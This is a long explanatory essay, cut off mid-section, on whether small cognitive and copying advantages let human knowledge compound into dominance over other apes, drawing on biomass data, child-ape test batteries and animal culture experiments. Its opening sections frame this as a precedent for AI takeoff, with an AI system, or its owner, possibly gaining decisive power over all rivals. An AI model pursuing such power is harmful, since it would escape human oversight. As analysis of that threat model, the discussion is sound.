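# Whether small cognitive advantages compound into decisive power through cumulative culture

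## The puzzle of human dominance and why it matters for AI

Humans are great apes, and their closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) dates the last common ancestor of all three to 5 to 7 million years ago. Since then, brain size has roughly tripled in the human lineage, and humans have settled every continent except Antarctica. The other great apes still live in the forests and woodlands of tropical Africa and Southeast Asia, and their numbers are shrinking. Anthropologists have proposed many reasons why humans gained so much power over the other apes, including language, cooperation, fire and plain intelligence.

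One explanation is cultural. On this view, early humans were only a little better than other apes at learning from each other, but that was enough for knowledge to outlive the people who found it. Each generation added to it, until inherited skill mattered far more than anything one person could work out alone. For this reason, in *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Henrich (2018) credits "collective brains" over innate intelligence.

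The explanation also matters for forecasting AI. Software can copy what it has learned from one machine to another, so if a modest edge in passing on knowledge turned an African ape into the dominant animal on Earth, a modest edge might do something similar for AI systems, and in far less time. Forecasters have long disputed whether AI would surpass human ability quickly or slowly, and human evolution is one of the few precedents either side can argue from.

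### How large the gap is

Ecologists often compare animals by biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger, Sender and colleagues, 2023) estimates the biomass of humans at about 390 million tonnes, livestock at about 630 million, and wild marine mammals, such as whales and seals, at about 40 million. *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) puts humans at 36 percent of total mammal biomass, livestock and pets at 59 percent, and all wild mammals at 5 percent. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

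The total for wild mammals is the least certain figure, because researchers have global population counts for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and have to model the rest. Critics led by Santini instead used local population densities and got 55 million tonnes from just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten species made up about 85 percent of that mass and that the method yields unreasonably large populations. The dispute makes little difference to the puzzle, since adding the critics' 55 million tonnes to the marine total still leaves wild mammals at less than a tenth of all mammal mass.

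Biomass is an odd measure of power, though. Cattle account for 38 percent of mammal mass, slightly more than people do, but they are numerous because people breed them, not because they are dominant. A better sign of human dominance is that people largely determine how many animals of other species there are.

The human population was 8.2 billion in 2024, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the species' Red List entry, gives estimates for four subspecies that add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 chimpanzees, or around one for every 20,000 people. Later surveys collected in State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* widen the range to roughly 300,000 to 670,000. Adding the overview's figures for bonobos, gorillas and orangutans brings the total for all non-human great apes to about a million.

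Chimpanzees have the widest range of any of these apes. It covers a little over 2.6 million square kilometres, in patches from Senegal to Tanzania, which is under 2 percent of Earth's land. Even there, their survival depends heavily on what people do. Humle and colleagues list poaching, forest clearance and disease as the main threats. Protection against the first two comes from national and international law, which people also make.

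### How late the power came

Very little of this was visible for most of the time since the split. The dates below are rounded, and the last column takes the split as 6 million years ago. (*The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million, which would shrink the later shares a little further.)

| Event | Years ago | Share of the lineage's history that came afterwards |
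|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 5–7 million | 100% |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million | 55% |
| Main growth of the brain begins | about 2 million | 33% |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | about 300,000 | 5% |
| Farming | about 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Writing | about 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 250 | 0.004% |

The biomass record shows the same pattern. About 100,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* had already existed for some 200,000 years, land mammals weighed roughly 120 million tonnes in total, and essentially all of them were wild, according to Our World in Data. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that as late as the 1850s, wild mammals on land and at sea still weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, at some 200 million tonnes each. Since then, the combined weight of humans and their domesticated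 mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. This imbalance developed in less than two centuries, and it required fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land as well as intelligence.

Humans gained some of this power early. Large mammals disappeared from one continent after another as humans arrived, when, Our World in Data estimates, probably fewer than 5 million people were alive. Even this small population of foragers, with spears and fire, could help drive the mammoths to extinction. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* stresses that estimates of wild herds before human impact rest on thin evidence, so it is hard to say how much humans reduced mammal life. Still, humans seem to have dominated large prey for tens of thousands of years, but have been dominant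 on the present scale for only about two centuries.

Population figures roughly show the acceleration. A population that grows from N₀ to N₁ over t years has an average doubling time of t / log₂(N₁/N₀). Suppose there were 5 million people at the start of farming. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives about 600 million for the year 1700, which is 6.9 doublings in some 11,700 years, or one every 1,700 years. From 1700 to 2024 the population doubled another 3.8 times, or once every 86 years. The doubling time fell about twentyfold, whereas growth at a constant percentage rate would have kept it fixed. Population is only a stand-in for knowledge or power, and this growth is already ending. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

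A curve like that has more than one possible explanation, and we can't tell from the dates alone which is right. Knowledge that builds on itself from a tiny base would look flat for a very long time and then shoot up. But the curve would look the same if little had happened until some late change, such as farming or coal, set growth going.

### The terms of the argument

Social learning is learning from other individuals or from what they leave behind, as when a girl learns to weave by watching her aunt or by unpicking an old basket. Individual learning is learning through one's own trial, error and reasoning, as when a castaway tests unfamiliar berries one at a time. Most learning mixes the two, as Colagè and d'Errico point out. For example, an apprentice may copy the master's grip but learn how hard to strike by trial and error.

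Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that successive generations improve until no individual could have invented it alone. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses the smartphone as an example. It traces the term to Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who introduced it in 1993 to explain the disparity between human and animal cultures. A tradition may improve over generations and still be something that one clever animal could have invented alone, so it can meet one part of the definition without the other. Derex suspects that some of the disagreement over whether animals have cumulative culture arises because researchers have never agreed on what makes a culture cumulative.

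The ratchet effect is the retention of improvements, so that later learners can start from them. Schoolchildren, for instance, learn the digits 0 to 9 without first working through Roman numerals. Retention alone gives only steady progress. When growth compounds, each gain also raises the rate or size of later gains, as when printing brought books to more people and some of those readers became inventors.

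The terms "takeoff" and "decisive power" come from the debate about AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Almost anyone would call a takeoff of six months fast and one of thirty years slow. Decisive power is an advantage large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, even if they combine. For example, even if every chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan alive acted together, they could not stop humans from clearing a forest.

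### Five premises

With those terms, the argument from human history to AI runs as follows.

1. The initial cognitive difference between humans and other apes was small.
2. That difference enabled knowledge to accumulate across generations.
3. The accumulation compounded.
4. The result was decisive power over other species.
5. AI systems could repeat the pattern.

Cognitive tests are the main evidence on premise 1, but they are indirect. Psychologists cannot test an ape that lived six million years ago, so they give the same tasks to living apes and young children. Premise 2 depends partly on studies of animal culture. If other species also build up knowledge over generations, then accumulation alone did not set humans apart, and the explanation must lie in how human accumulation differs. Mathematical models also bear on this premise by showing how small a difference in copying could separate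 a population that keeps its knowledge from one that loses it.

Models are again a source of evidence for premise 3, along with laboratory experiments in which groups of people improve a tool or technique over several "generations" of participants, and the archaeological record, where a compounding process should show up as accelerating change. The figures above leave little doubt about the outcome in premise 4, but the claim that it results from accumulated knowledge needs historical evidence. Humans might owe their power mainly to something else, or to knowledge only in combination with a lucky supply of domesticable animals and coal.

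Premise 5 is an inference from the human case to AI, so evidence about apes can support it only so far. It also needs evidence about how AI systems store and pass on what they learn, and about what groups of AI agents do when they can build on each other's work. AI's advantages might compound for different reasons than human ones did, so the premise could be true even if the first four were false. It could also be false if they were true, because humans rose among animals that had no comparable stock of knowledge, whereas AI systems are arriving among people who have an enormous one and who wrote most of what the systems learn from.

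The argument is also ambiguous about who holds the power. In premise 4, the holder is a whole species. No single tribe or state has ever held decisive power over the rest of humanity. In premise 5, the holder might be AI systems as a class, one system, or the company that owns it. The human precedent is much closer to the first case than to the other two.

### What "small" means

Premise 1 hangs on the word "small", and people who make the argument use it in at least three senses.

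The first is genetic. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2 percent of the DNA positions that researchers can line up between the two species, according to the original chimpanzee genome paper. The percentage depends on the method. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, reports 1.93 percent from newer and more complete sequences, and suggests that the older count may have left out some small insertions and deletions. The percentage also doesn't cover the whole genome. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* notes that earlier reference genomes could not resolve some of the most changeable regions, including ones that hold gene families found in only one lineage. A difference of 1.93 percent across the 2.8 billion positions compared is about 54 million differences. Most of them probably do nothing, but a few could matter a great deal, so the total is a poor measure of how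 much the two species differ mentally.

The second sense is brain size. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres and a human's about 1,350. A zoologist would consider this threefold difference extreme for an animal of human weight, but it looks modest to an AI developer used to giving each new model many times the computation of the last. Premise 1 is also about the *initial* difference, and most of the growth came after the first stone tools. Some of that growth may be a consequence of culture, as Henrich himself believes, in which case the tripling is partly a result of compounding and can't all be counted as part of the initial difference.

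The third sense is performance on tests, meaning how much better humans do than apes on the same problem. This comparison can mislead if the humans are educated adults, because they draw on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, including counting and writing, and that knowledge is what the argument is supposed to explain. Young children are a fairer comparison, though even a two-year-old has had two years of exposure to other people's words and tools.

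These senses support different conclusions about AI. If a small genetic change produced a much abler mind, then a minor change in design can bring a large jump in ability. If a slightly abler mind came to dominate the planet, then a minor lead in ability can grow into a large lead in power. A developer might worry about either, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The two even conflict, because the larger the mental jump those few genetic changes produced, the less true it is that the first humans were only slightly more capable than other apes. The 1 percent difference in DNA therefore doesn't justify a warning about a slightly better AI system. The compounding argument requires a small difference in ability, and the evidence for that has to come from tests.

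## Cognitive tests: how far apart are humans and other apes?

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived at a care centre in Indonesian Borneo. None of them had seen the tests before.

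Herrmann and colleagues tested two accounts of human intelligence against each other. The first is that humans have more general intelligence than other apes, so they remember better, learn faster and plan further ahead on any kind of problem. Children should then outperform apes by a similar margin on every task. The second, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans differ from other apes chiefly in skills for learning from others, and that their other abilities grow from these skills. If that is right, children at some age should handle objects no better than apes do but already be well ahead in dealing with people.

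### Scores with objects and with people

The battery had 16 tasks and took each subject three to five hours. In the physical tasks, subjects had to keep track of a reward while the tester moved its hiding place, choose the larger of two quantities, tell from a noise where food was hidden, or rake in a reward with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution the tester had just shown them, use the tester's gestures to find a reward, follow the tester's gaze, or work out what the tester was trying and failing to do. The last two measure "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others see, want and believe.

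| Task group | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that this strongly supported the cultural intelligence hypothesis and did not support a general cognitive difference.

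Children and chimpanzees tied on causality because large differences on individual tasks happened to cancel out. On the stick task, which each subject tried only once, 74 percent of chimpanzees succeeded and only 23 percent of children. The children led by 10 to 24 points on each of the other three causality tasks, averaging 80 percent to the chimpanzees' 63 percent. The social average depends just as heavily on one task, social learning, which tested copying and had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. On another social task, gesturing to the tester to get a hidden reward, the three species did equally well.

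Guessing also shrinks the measured differences between subjects. A subject who knows the answer on a share *k* of trials, and guesses on the rest with success rate *c*, will score *k* + (1 − *k*)*c* on average. A difference in *k* is therefore multiplied by (1 − *c*) in the scores, so if half of all guesses succeed, the difference is halved. Lucky guesses were possible on 90 percent of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones, so part of the contrast between the two domains may come from task format.

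Herrmann and colleagues themselves raised the alternative that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes in general, with minds as one example. The causality tasks on which children did well all required a judgement about something out of sight, such as food that rattles inside a cup, and other people's intentions are out of sight too. Herrmann and colleagues thought it plausible that this skill evolved for understanding people and only later spread to objects, but their scores can't show which came first.

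### How the gap changes with age

This comparison can be criticized for setting toddlers against apes of all ages, including adults. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) avoided this problem by testing 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all about two, three or four years old, on nine social and five physical tasks. At two, the children were ahead on the social tasks and level on the physical ones. By three they were also ahead on the physical tasks, and by four they were far ahead on both. The apes' scores did not change significantly over those ages.

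Apes are not weaned until about four, so they might catch up with children later. Wobber et al. tested this by following 44 young apes through three yearly rounds of testing, which together covered the ages from two to eight. The apes improved by an average of 9 percent on the physical tasks and 6 percent on the social ones, while the children had gained more than 30 percent on both in two years. Even at eight, most of the apes failed two tasks that most children could do by three. One was copying a demonstrated action. In the other, the subject watched an adult try and fail to join two pieces of pipe, was handed the pieces, and had to work out what the adult had meant to do.

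Children's skills also seem to be related to one another by this age in a way that young apes' skills are not. Of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen tasks, 38 correlated significantly in children, so a child who did well on one task in a pair tended to do well on the other. Only five pairs correlated significantly in apes, about as many as chance alone would produce. After a stricter statistical correction, eight correlations remained significant in children and none in apes.

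Wobber et al. interpret these results as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that social skills develop first and help the others develop. The timing fits, but four-year-olds have also had two more years of conversation, toys and adult help than two-year-olds, and their brains have kept growing. Wobber et al. acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of social skills from that of language. A child with a faster general learning system would also start level with an ape and then pull ahead.

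The answer for premise 1 therefore depends on the age at which children are tested. Two-year-olds do about as well as apes on tasks with objects, while four-year-olds do better. Neither age is obviously the right one to use, because testing earlier gives culture less time to affect the results but misses any inborn ability that takes longer than two years to mature.

### Human testers and captive apes

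Every tester in both studies was human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children in the 2007 study also had a parent in the room. Primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees, argued for years that such comparisons systematically disadvantage apes.

Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the other party was a human or an ape. They had also measured how readily subjects approached new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. Wobber et al. conceded that in one eye-tracking study chimpanzees followed a human's gaze less readily than another chimpanzee's. But they noted that unfamiliarity with humans would hold back a two-year-old ape as much as a four-year-old one, so it can't explain why the gap grows with age. It also can't easily explain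 the children's growing lead on physical tasks, where the tester hardly matters.

Kalan and Tennie (2026) review the more direct checks in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*. Kalan works mainly with wild apes and Tennie with captive ones, and they wrote the paper because the two camps had argued for decades without addressing each other's points. Apes still did not copy actions when experimenters replaced the human demonstrator with a trained ape or the subject's own mother. Children still copied when experimenters put them behind bars like the apes. Tennie took part in several of these experiments, so they are not a neutral check. They also mostly tested copying, so they are weaker evidence about gaze and gesture, where a human partner might matter more.

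Captivity is a harder problem, because many sanctuary apes are orphans of hunting or the illegal live-animal trade and grow up with fewer challenges than they would in a forest. Wobber et al. compared 13 orphans with 13 mother-reared apes. The mother-reared apes did better on the physical tasks, but there was no significant difference on the social tasks. With so few animals, a modest social difference could have gone undetected. If the physical effect is real, the 2007 tie between chimpanzees and children on physical tasks may overstate the children's relative ability, since Wobber et al. also tested apes at one of the 2007 study's two chimpanzee sanctuaries.

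Boesch worried about the chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, the subjects of many experiments on copying, because they came from a medical research facility. Kalan and Tennie answer that the zoo's other apes, which had no such past, also failed to copy actions, as did sanctuary chimpanzees. They also point out that captivity can help apes. Orangutans with early human contact are more curious and explore more, and zoo orangutans watch each other more closely than wild ones do. Wild apes aren't a clean baseline either, because hunting, disease and shrinking forests have disrupted many wild groups and left orphans there too. Kalan and Tennie conclude that researchers should never treat results from deprived or traumatised apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. That seems right, so the captive scores are decent evidence about copying and weaker evidence about everything else.

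The children might also be unrepresentative. Every child in the two studies came from Germany, and nobody knows how much the scores would change in a society where adults spend less time playing pointing and hiding games with toddlers.

### Shared intentionality and its critics

Michael Tomasello, a co-author of both studies, has a more exact proposal than "social skills" for what might set humans apart. According to his shared intentionality theory, only humans have the skills and motivation to form joint goals and share attention, with each aware that the other is doing so too. For example, two people carrying a table know that they are doing it together, whereas the theory holds that two chimpanzees chasing the same monkey are each hunting for themselves.

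Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, summarise the theory's account of human evolution before criticising it. On this account, a change of climate about 400,000 years ago pushed human ancestors into hunting and scavenging large animals in twos and threes. Anyone who could not cooperate starved, so natural selection favoured those who communicated well and shared fairly. Around 150,000 years ago, larger groups developed conventions and norms, along with teaching, conformity and cumulative culture. This timing is awkward for premise 1, because by 400,000 years ago the brains of human ancestors had been growing for well over a million years. If Tomasello is right, the decisive change was narrow, but it happened in animals that already had much larger brains than chimpanzees.

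Much of the evidence for the theory comes from pointing. An experimenter points at one of two containers, infants look in the right one, and apes typically choose at random. Tomasello's explanation is that apes do not expect anyone to offer helpful information. Sauciuc and Persson collect results that don't fit:

- Apes that grew up with a lot of human contact do better on the task, and others can learn to follow a point after about a dozen exposures.
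- Apes also do better when the experimenter calls out or turns bodily towards the container, as another ape might.
- Chimpanzees and bonobos are more likely to give an alarm call when their companions have not noticed the threat, which looks a good deal like informing them.
- A study of infants in six settings, three human and three chimpanzee, found no feature of joint attention that only the humans had. The variation among human infants overlapped with the variation among chimpanzees.

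Sauciuc and Persson looked for findings against the theory, and they call their review selective. They argue persuasively against a gulf between humans and other apes, though they don't claim that apes cooperate as well as people do. An animal that learns to follow a pointing finger in a dozen tries doesn't lack the ability altogether. Tomasello (2018) recalls that later work also forced him to soften a conclusion from his early experiments, that chimpanzees reproduce only the result of a demonstration whereas children copy the actions.

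Moll (2016) criticises the theory from the opposite side. In her view, shared intentionality shapes all human thought, so human reasoning about objects can't be ape reasoning with a social layer on top. If she is right, a toddler and a chimpanzee with equal scores on the physical tasks could have found the same grape by reasoning differently. She also doubts that living chimpanzees are a good model of the last common ancestor, which is a concern for everything in this section. Chimpanzees have had as long to evolve since the split as humans have, so some of the difference in scores may have come from changes in chimpanzees.

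### A larger general capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that humans evolved a greater capacity to process information of any kind, meaning the amount a mind can store, and pass between its systems, per unit of time. They think the search for a special human skill is a mistake. Researchers have proposed theory of mind, grammar, imitation, analogy and several other skills as the key to human uniqueness, and they cannot all be right. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the greater capacity to a larger number of neurons across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which develops for longer before birth in humans than in other primates.

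Some of the evidence comes from learning speed on tasks with no social content. In the oddity task, the subject sees three wooden objects and finds food under the one that is different. Chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to choose correctly 90 percent of the time, and monkeys about 3,500. Children aged three to five needed about 200, and six-year-olds fewer than 100. On a task of telling sequences apart, people reached 90 percent in 30 trials and macaques in 400. There is a similar gap in memory. People can learn to recognise 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

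These differences are big, but several of them are between humans and monkeys rather than apes. The human subjects were also older than the toddlers in the 2007 study. A five-year-old has played many games with rules and may suspect from the start that the wooden-block task has one too. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's speed partly to instruction.

The most famous result on ape memory comes from a task in which numerals flash on a screen for a fraction of a second and the subject has to touch the places where they appeared, in ascending order. According to *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee had outperformed university students at this kind of task, but the chimpanzee had trained intensively and the students had not. When Cook and Wilson gave students equivalent training in 2010, the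 students did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that had practised such a task for a year, in four 50-trial sessions a week, or about 10,000 trials in total. With five numerals, their accuracy was generally within the human range. With six, they scored 65 percent and humans scored 80 percent. In the card game of finding matching pairs, chimpanzees keep track of fewer than four cards, while people keep track of about twelve. So the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans has not held up, but their memory for a few flashed positions is close to ours. Laland and Seed add that humans and other animals also retain items for similar lengths of time and resist interference similarly well.

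Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a difference of degree could produce language and mathematics because a mind can't detect many rules unless it can hold enough items at once. Someone who can keep only three letters in mind will see AB or ABA but never the repetition in ABAB. An analogy, such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar", also needs four items. As a parallel, they cite a theorem from computer science about a computer reading an input of length *n*. If its working memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), it can recognise only "regular" patterns, the sort that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle. It needs more memory to recognise nested patterns, such as a run of As followed by exactly as many Bs.

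The theorem proves that such thresholds exist, but not which side of one chimpanzees are on. Chimpanzees that can recall five numerals can hold four items in mind, at least when the items are numerals. Some chimpanzees also solve analogy-like problems after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Holding items in mind and relating them may be separate abilities, and Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that nobody yet has a good direct measure of the capacity they mean.

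Cantlon and Piantadosi also have to explain why toddlers in the 2007 study tied with chimpanzees on space and quantity. One answer is that those tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. On the spatial memory task, for instance, children scored 91 percent and chimpanzees 95, so neither group had much room to do better. The two researchers suggest that apes copy poorly because learning from a demonstration is harder than learning alone, since the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. Apes with less general capacity would then fail at copying before they failed at most other tasks, and a general difference would look like a social one. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, however, that researchers have rarely compared how fast different species learn alone and from others.

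### No single trait

Laland and Seed reviewed the main candidates for what makes human thinking special: memory and foresight, tool use, problem solving, social understanding, communication and general intelligence. They concluded that no uniquely human trait can explain the gap by itself. Western scrub-jays store extra food in a room where they have learned to expect no breakfast. A crow has bent a piece of wire into a hook to reach food, which most children can't work out for themselves until they are about eight. Mice and rats also clearly show general intelligence, in the sense that individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

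Humans do stand out for being good at all of these things at once. Laland and Seed argue that this is because each ability helps the others develop as a child grows. Words help children think about other people's thoughts, which helps them learn from teachers, who teach them more words. This explanation also fits the strong correlations that Wobber et al. found in children.

The conclusion depends somewhat on how finely one divides the traits. Laland and Seed grant that language as a whole may well be unique to humans, and that only its components appear in other animals. They also disagree with Cantlon and Piantadosi about how much researchers know. They found few direct comparisons of general thinking in humans and other animals, and little evidence so far that humans are vastly better at it, though they think it quite possible because the brains differ so much. Cantlon and Piantadosi wrote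 three years later and put more weight on learning speeds, but much of their data is decades old.

### Small, specific or general

In these tests, toddlers were much better than chimpanzees at copying a solution, the skill that matters most to the cultural explanation. Toddlers copied the demonstrated solution 86 percent of the time and chimpanzees 10 percent, and the checks with ape demonstrators make it hard to attribute this difference to the testers. The gap between humans and apes is small only when toddlers are compared with apes on physical problems.

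That doesn't refute premise 1, which concerns only the initial difference. Copying, like brain size, may have improved because of culture. If slightly better copying once got our ancestors better food, natural selection would have kept improving it. The first ancestors to build on each other's discoveries may have been only a little better at copying than chimpanzees are now, though no test of living animals can show whether they were.

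It is still unclear whether the difference is specific or general. Both accounts allow for children to tie with apes at age two and differ widely from them at four. To separate the accounts, experimenters would have to give apes and children social and physical problems that demand equal amounts of information, and the existing batteries don't do that. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a modest biological change made individual humans much cleverer, and culture then multiplied an advantage that was already large. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, the first advantage could have been narrow, and most of what now looks like superior intelligence came later from other people.

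Tests of adults can't settle how far apart humans and other apes are, because culture changes people's brains as well as what they know. Learning to read reorganises parts of the brain, and reading is far too recent to be a product of natural selection. Laland and Seed suggest that humans would have looked less distinctive 50,000 years ago than they do today, even though their brains were about the same size.

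Apes raised by humans are the nearest thing to an experiment on how much of the gap is due to culture. They do better than other apes on many tests, so some of the apparent limits of the ape mind reflect a lack of schooling. But they still fall far short of children. In one study, a child and a bonobo both learned from infancy to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. Exposure to human culture is therefore not enough to close the gap without a human brain. Researchers don't know how much a human brain would achieve without the culture, because raising a child that way would be unethical.

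## Animal culture: what accumulates and where it stops

Toddlers copy a demonstrated solution far more readily than chimpanzees do. According to premise 2, a difference like this let human knowledge accumulate while other apes' knowledge did not. If so, groups of children, unlike groups of apes, should build on each other's discoveries, and the traditions of wild animals should be no better today than when they began. Experiments mostly support the prediction about groups, but the prediction about wild animals has held up less well.

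### A puzzle box in three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the last. Subjects had to slide a door, then press a button that let the door slide further, then turn a dial. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and children got bigger and prettier stickers at each stage. Dean and colleagues gave the box to whole groups so that anyone could watch whoever was ahead.

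| | Subjects | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4 | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22, later 18 | 53 | 2 | 0 |

In each of four more chimpanzee groups, the experimenters trained one female to solve all three stages and then returned her to the group, but this made little difference.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child told another what to do and 215 when a child gave away a sticker, and they saw no chimpanzee or monkey do either. All fifteen children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw others do. None of this was true of seven of the eight children who never solved the first stage. Dean and colleagues found little evidence for several other explanations, such as high-ranking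 animals monopolizing the box or chimpanzees being satisfied with carrot.

Victoria Horner objected in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that children might be less easy-going if they were working for candy. More damagingly, Dean and colleagues never checked whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* tested this and found that children can reach the final stage without any social support, so the box didn't require accumulation in the strict sense. Some of the children's lead may have come from being better at puzzles, since three- and four-year-olds also outperform apes on physical problems.

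### The zone of latent solutions

Researchers now check most claims about animal culture against the zone of latent solutions, the set of behaviours that members of a species could each invent unaided, given the right materials and ordinary conditions. If a behaviour lies inside the zone, its spread through a group doesn't show that anyone copied the technique. A young chimpanzee may see its mother busy with stones and nuts, become interested in them, and work out how to crack the nuts alone. The group then appears to have a tradition of technique, although each member has reinvented it.

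This matters for accumulation because a newcomer who has to reinvent every step can't get further than one individual can invent in a lifetime. Cumulative culture, by definition, requires behaviours that no individual could invent alone, and only behaviours outside the zone meet that requirement.

It is difficult to prove that an animal could not have learned a behaviour on its own. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which some chimpanzees learned from a demonstrator how to modify a tool. This looked like good evidence of copying until chimpanzees in a group without a demonstrator also discovered the full method.

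Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) recount a similar dispute over nut cracking in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. Captive chimpanzees with no relevant experience have invented nut cracking, which puts it inside the zone of latent solutions. Another team then left stones, whole nuts and cracked nuts for a wild community that had no nut-cracking tradition. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits over more than a year, and none cracked a nut. Critics replied that those chimpanzees may not have wanted nuts. The team also had no evidence that these chimpanzees could have learned the skill from others.

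### Two skills that no animal found alone

Van Leeuwen and colleagues designed an experiment to close both gaps. They worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary and gave each group a machine that dispensed peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back. The machines stood in the enclosures for three months, with about 75 balls around each. The chimpanzees tried hard, and each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts, but none worked the drawer. The machines then stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and no ball turned up inside.

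The experimenters next trained one female from each group in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. The statistical analysis compared the order in which they learned with who had watched whom. It suggests that each success a chimpanzee watched raised its rate of learning by at least 46 percent of the unaided rate. By that estimate, a chimpanzee that had watched ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successes and never managed one.

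Bridges, Royka and colleagues published a similar result on the same day in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). Their bees had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before they could push a red tab that uncovered sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without that extra reward.

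The bees may not have needed to imitate anything. All five that learned the task had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and observers often followed so closely that they made nearly the same movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the task. It is also unclear whether the chimpanzees learned the technique itself or something simpler, such as which objects to use and where. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say follow-up studies must determine this.

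A run of failures can't show that invention is impossible. If each chimpanzee independently had a probability *p* of discovering the drawer trick in three months, the chance that all 66 would fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁶, which stays above 5 percent for any *p* up to about 4.4 percent. Even if one chimpanzee in fifty could invent the skill, all 66 would fail about a quarter of the time. Bridges and colleagues likewise concede that one bee in a million might solve their box. It is therefore a very strong claim that no individual could have invented a skill in a species with hundreds of thousands of members.

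A bigger limitation for premise 2 is that people invented the skills in both experiments. The bees and chimpanzees could learn from others a skill beyond anything they had found for themselves, which is half of the ratchet effect. Neither experiment tested whether they could then add a step and pass that on. Wild bumblebees in temperate regions would have little chance to do this, because their colonies die each year and the young queens that survive have little opportunity to learn from experienced bees.

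### Traditions in the wild

Field researchers have the opposite problem, because the improvements they study are the animals' own but nobody controlled how they arose. Bighorn sheep, for example, do best in spring by following new growth up the mountains, because young plants are the most nutritious. Hunting and disease wiped out many herds, and from the early 1970s wildlife officials moved surviving sheep into the empty ranges.

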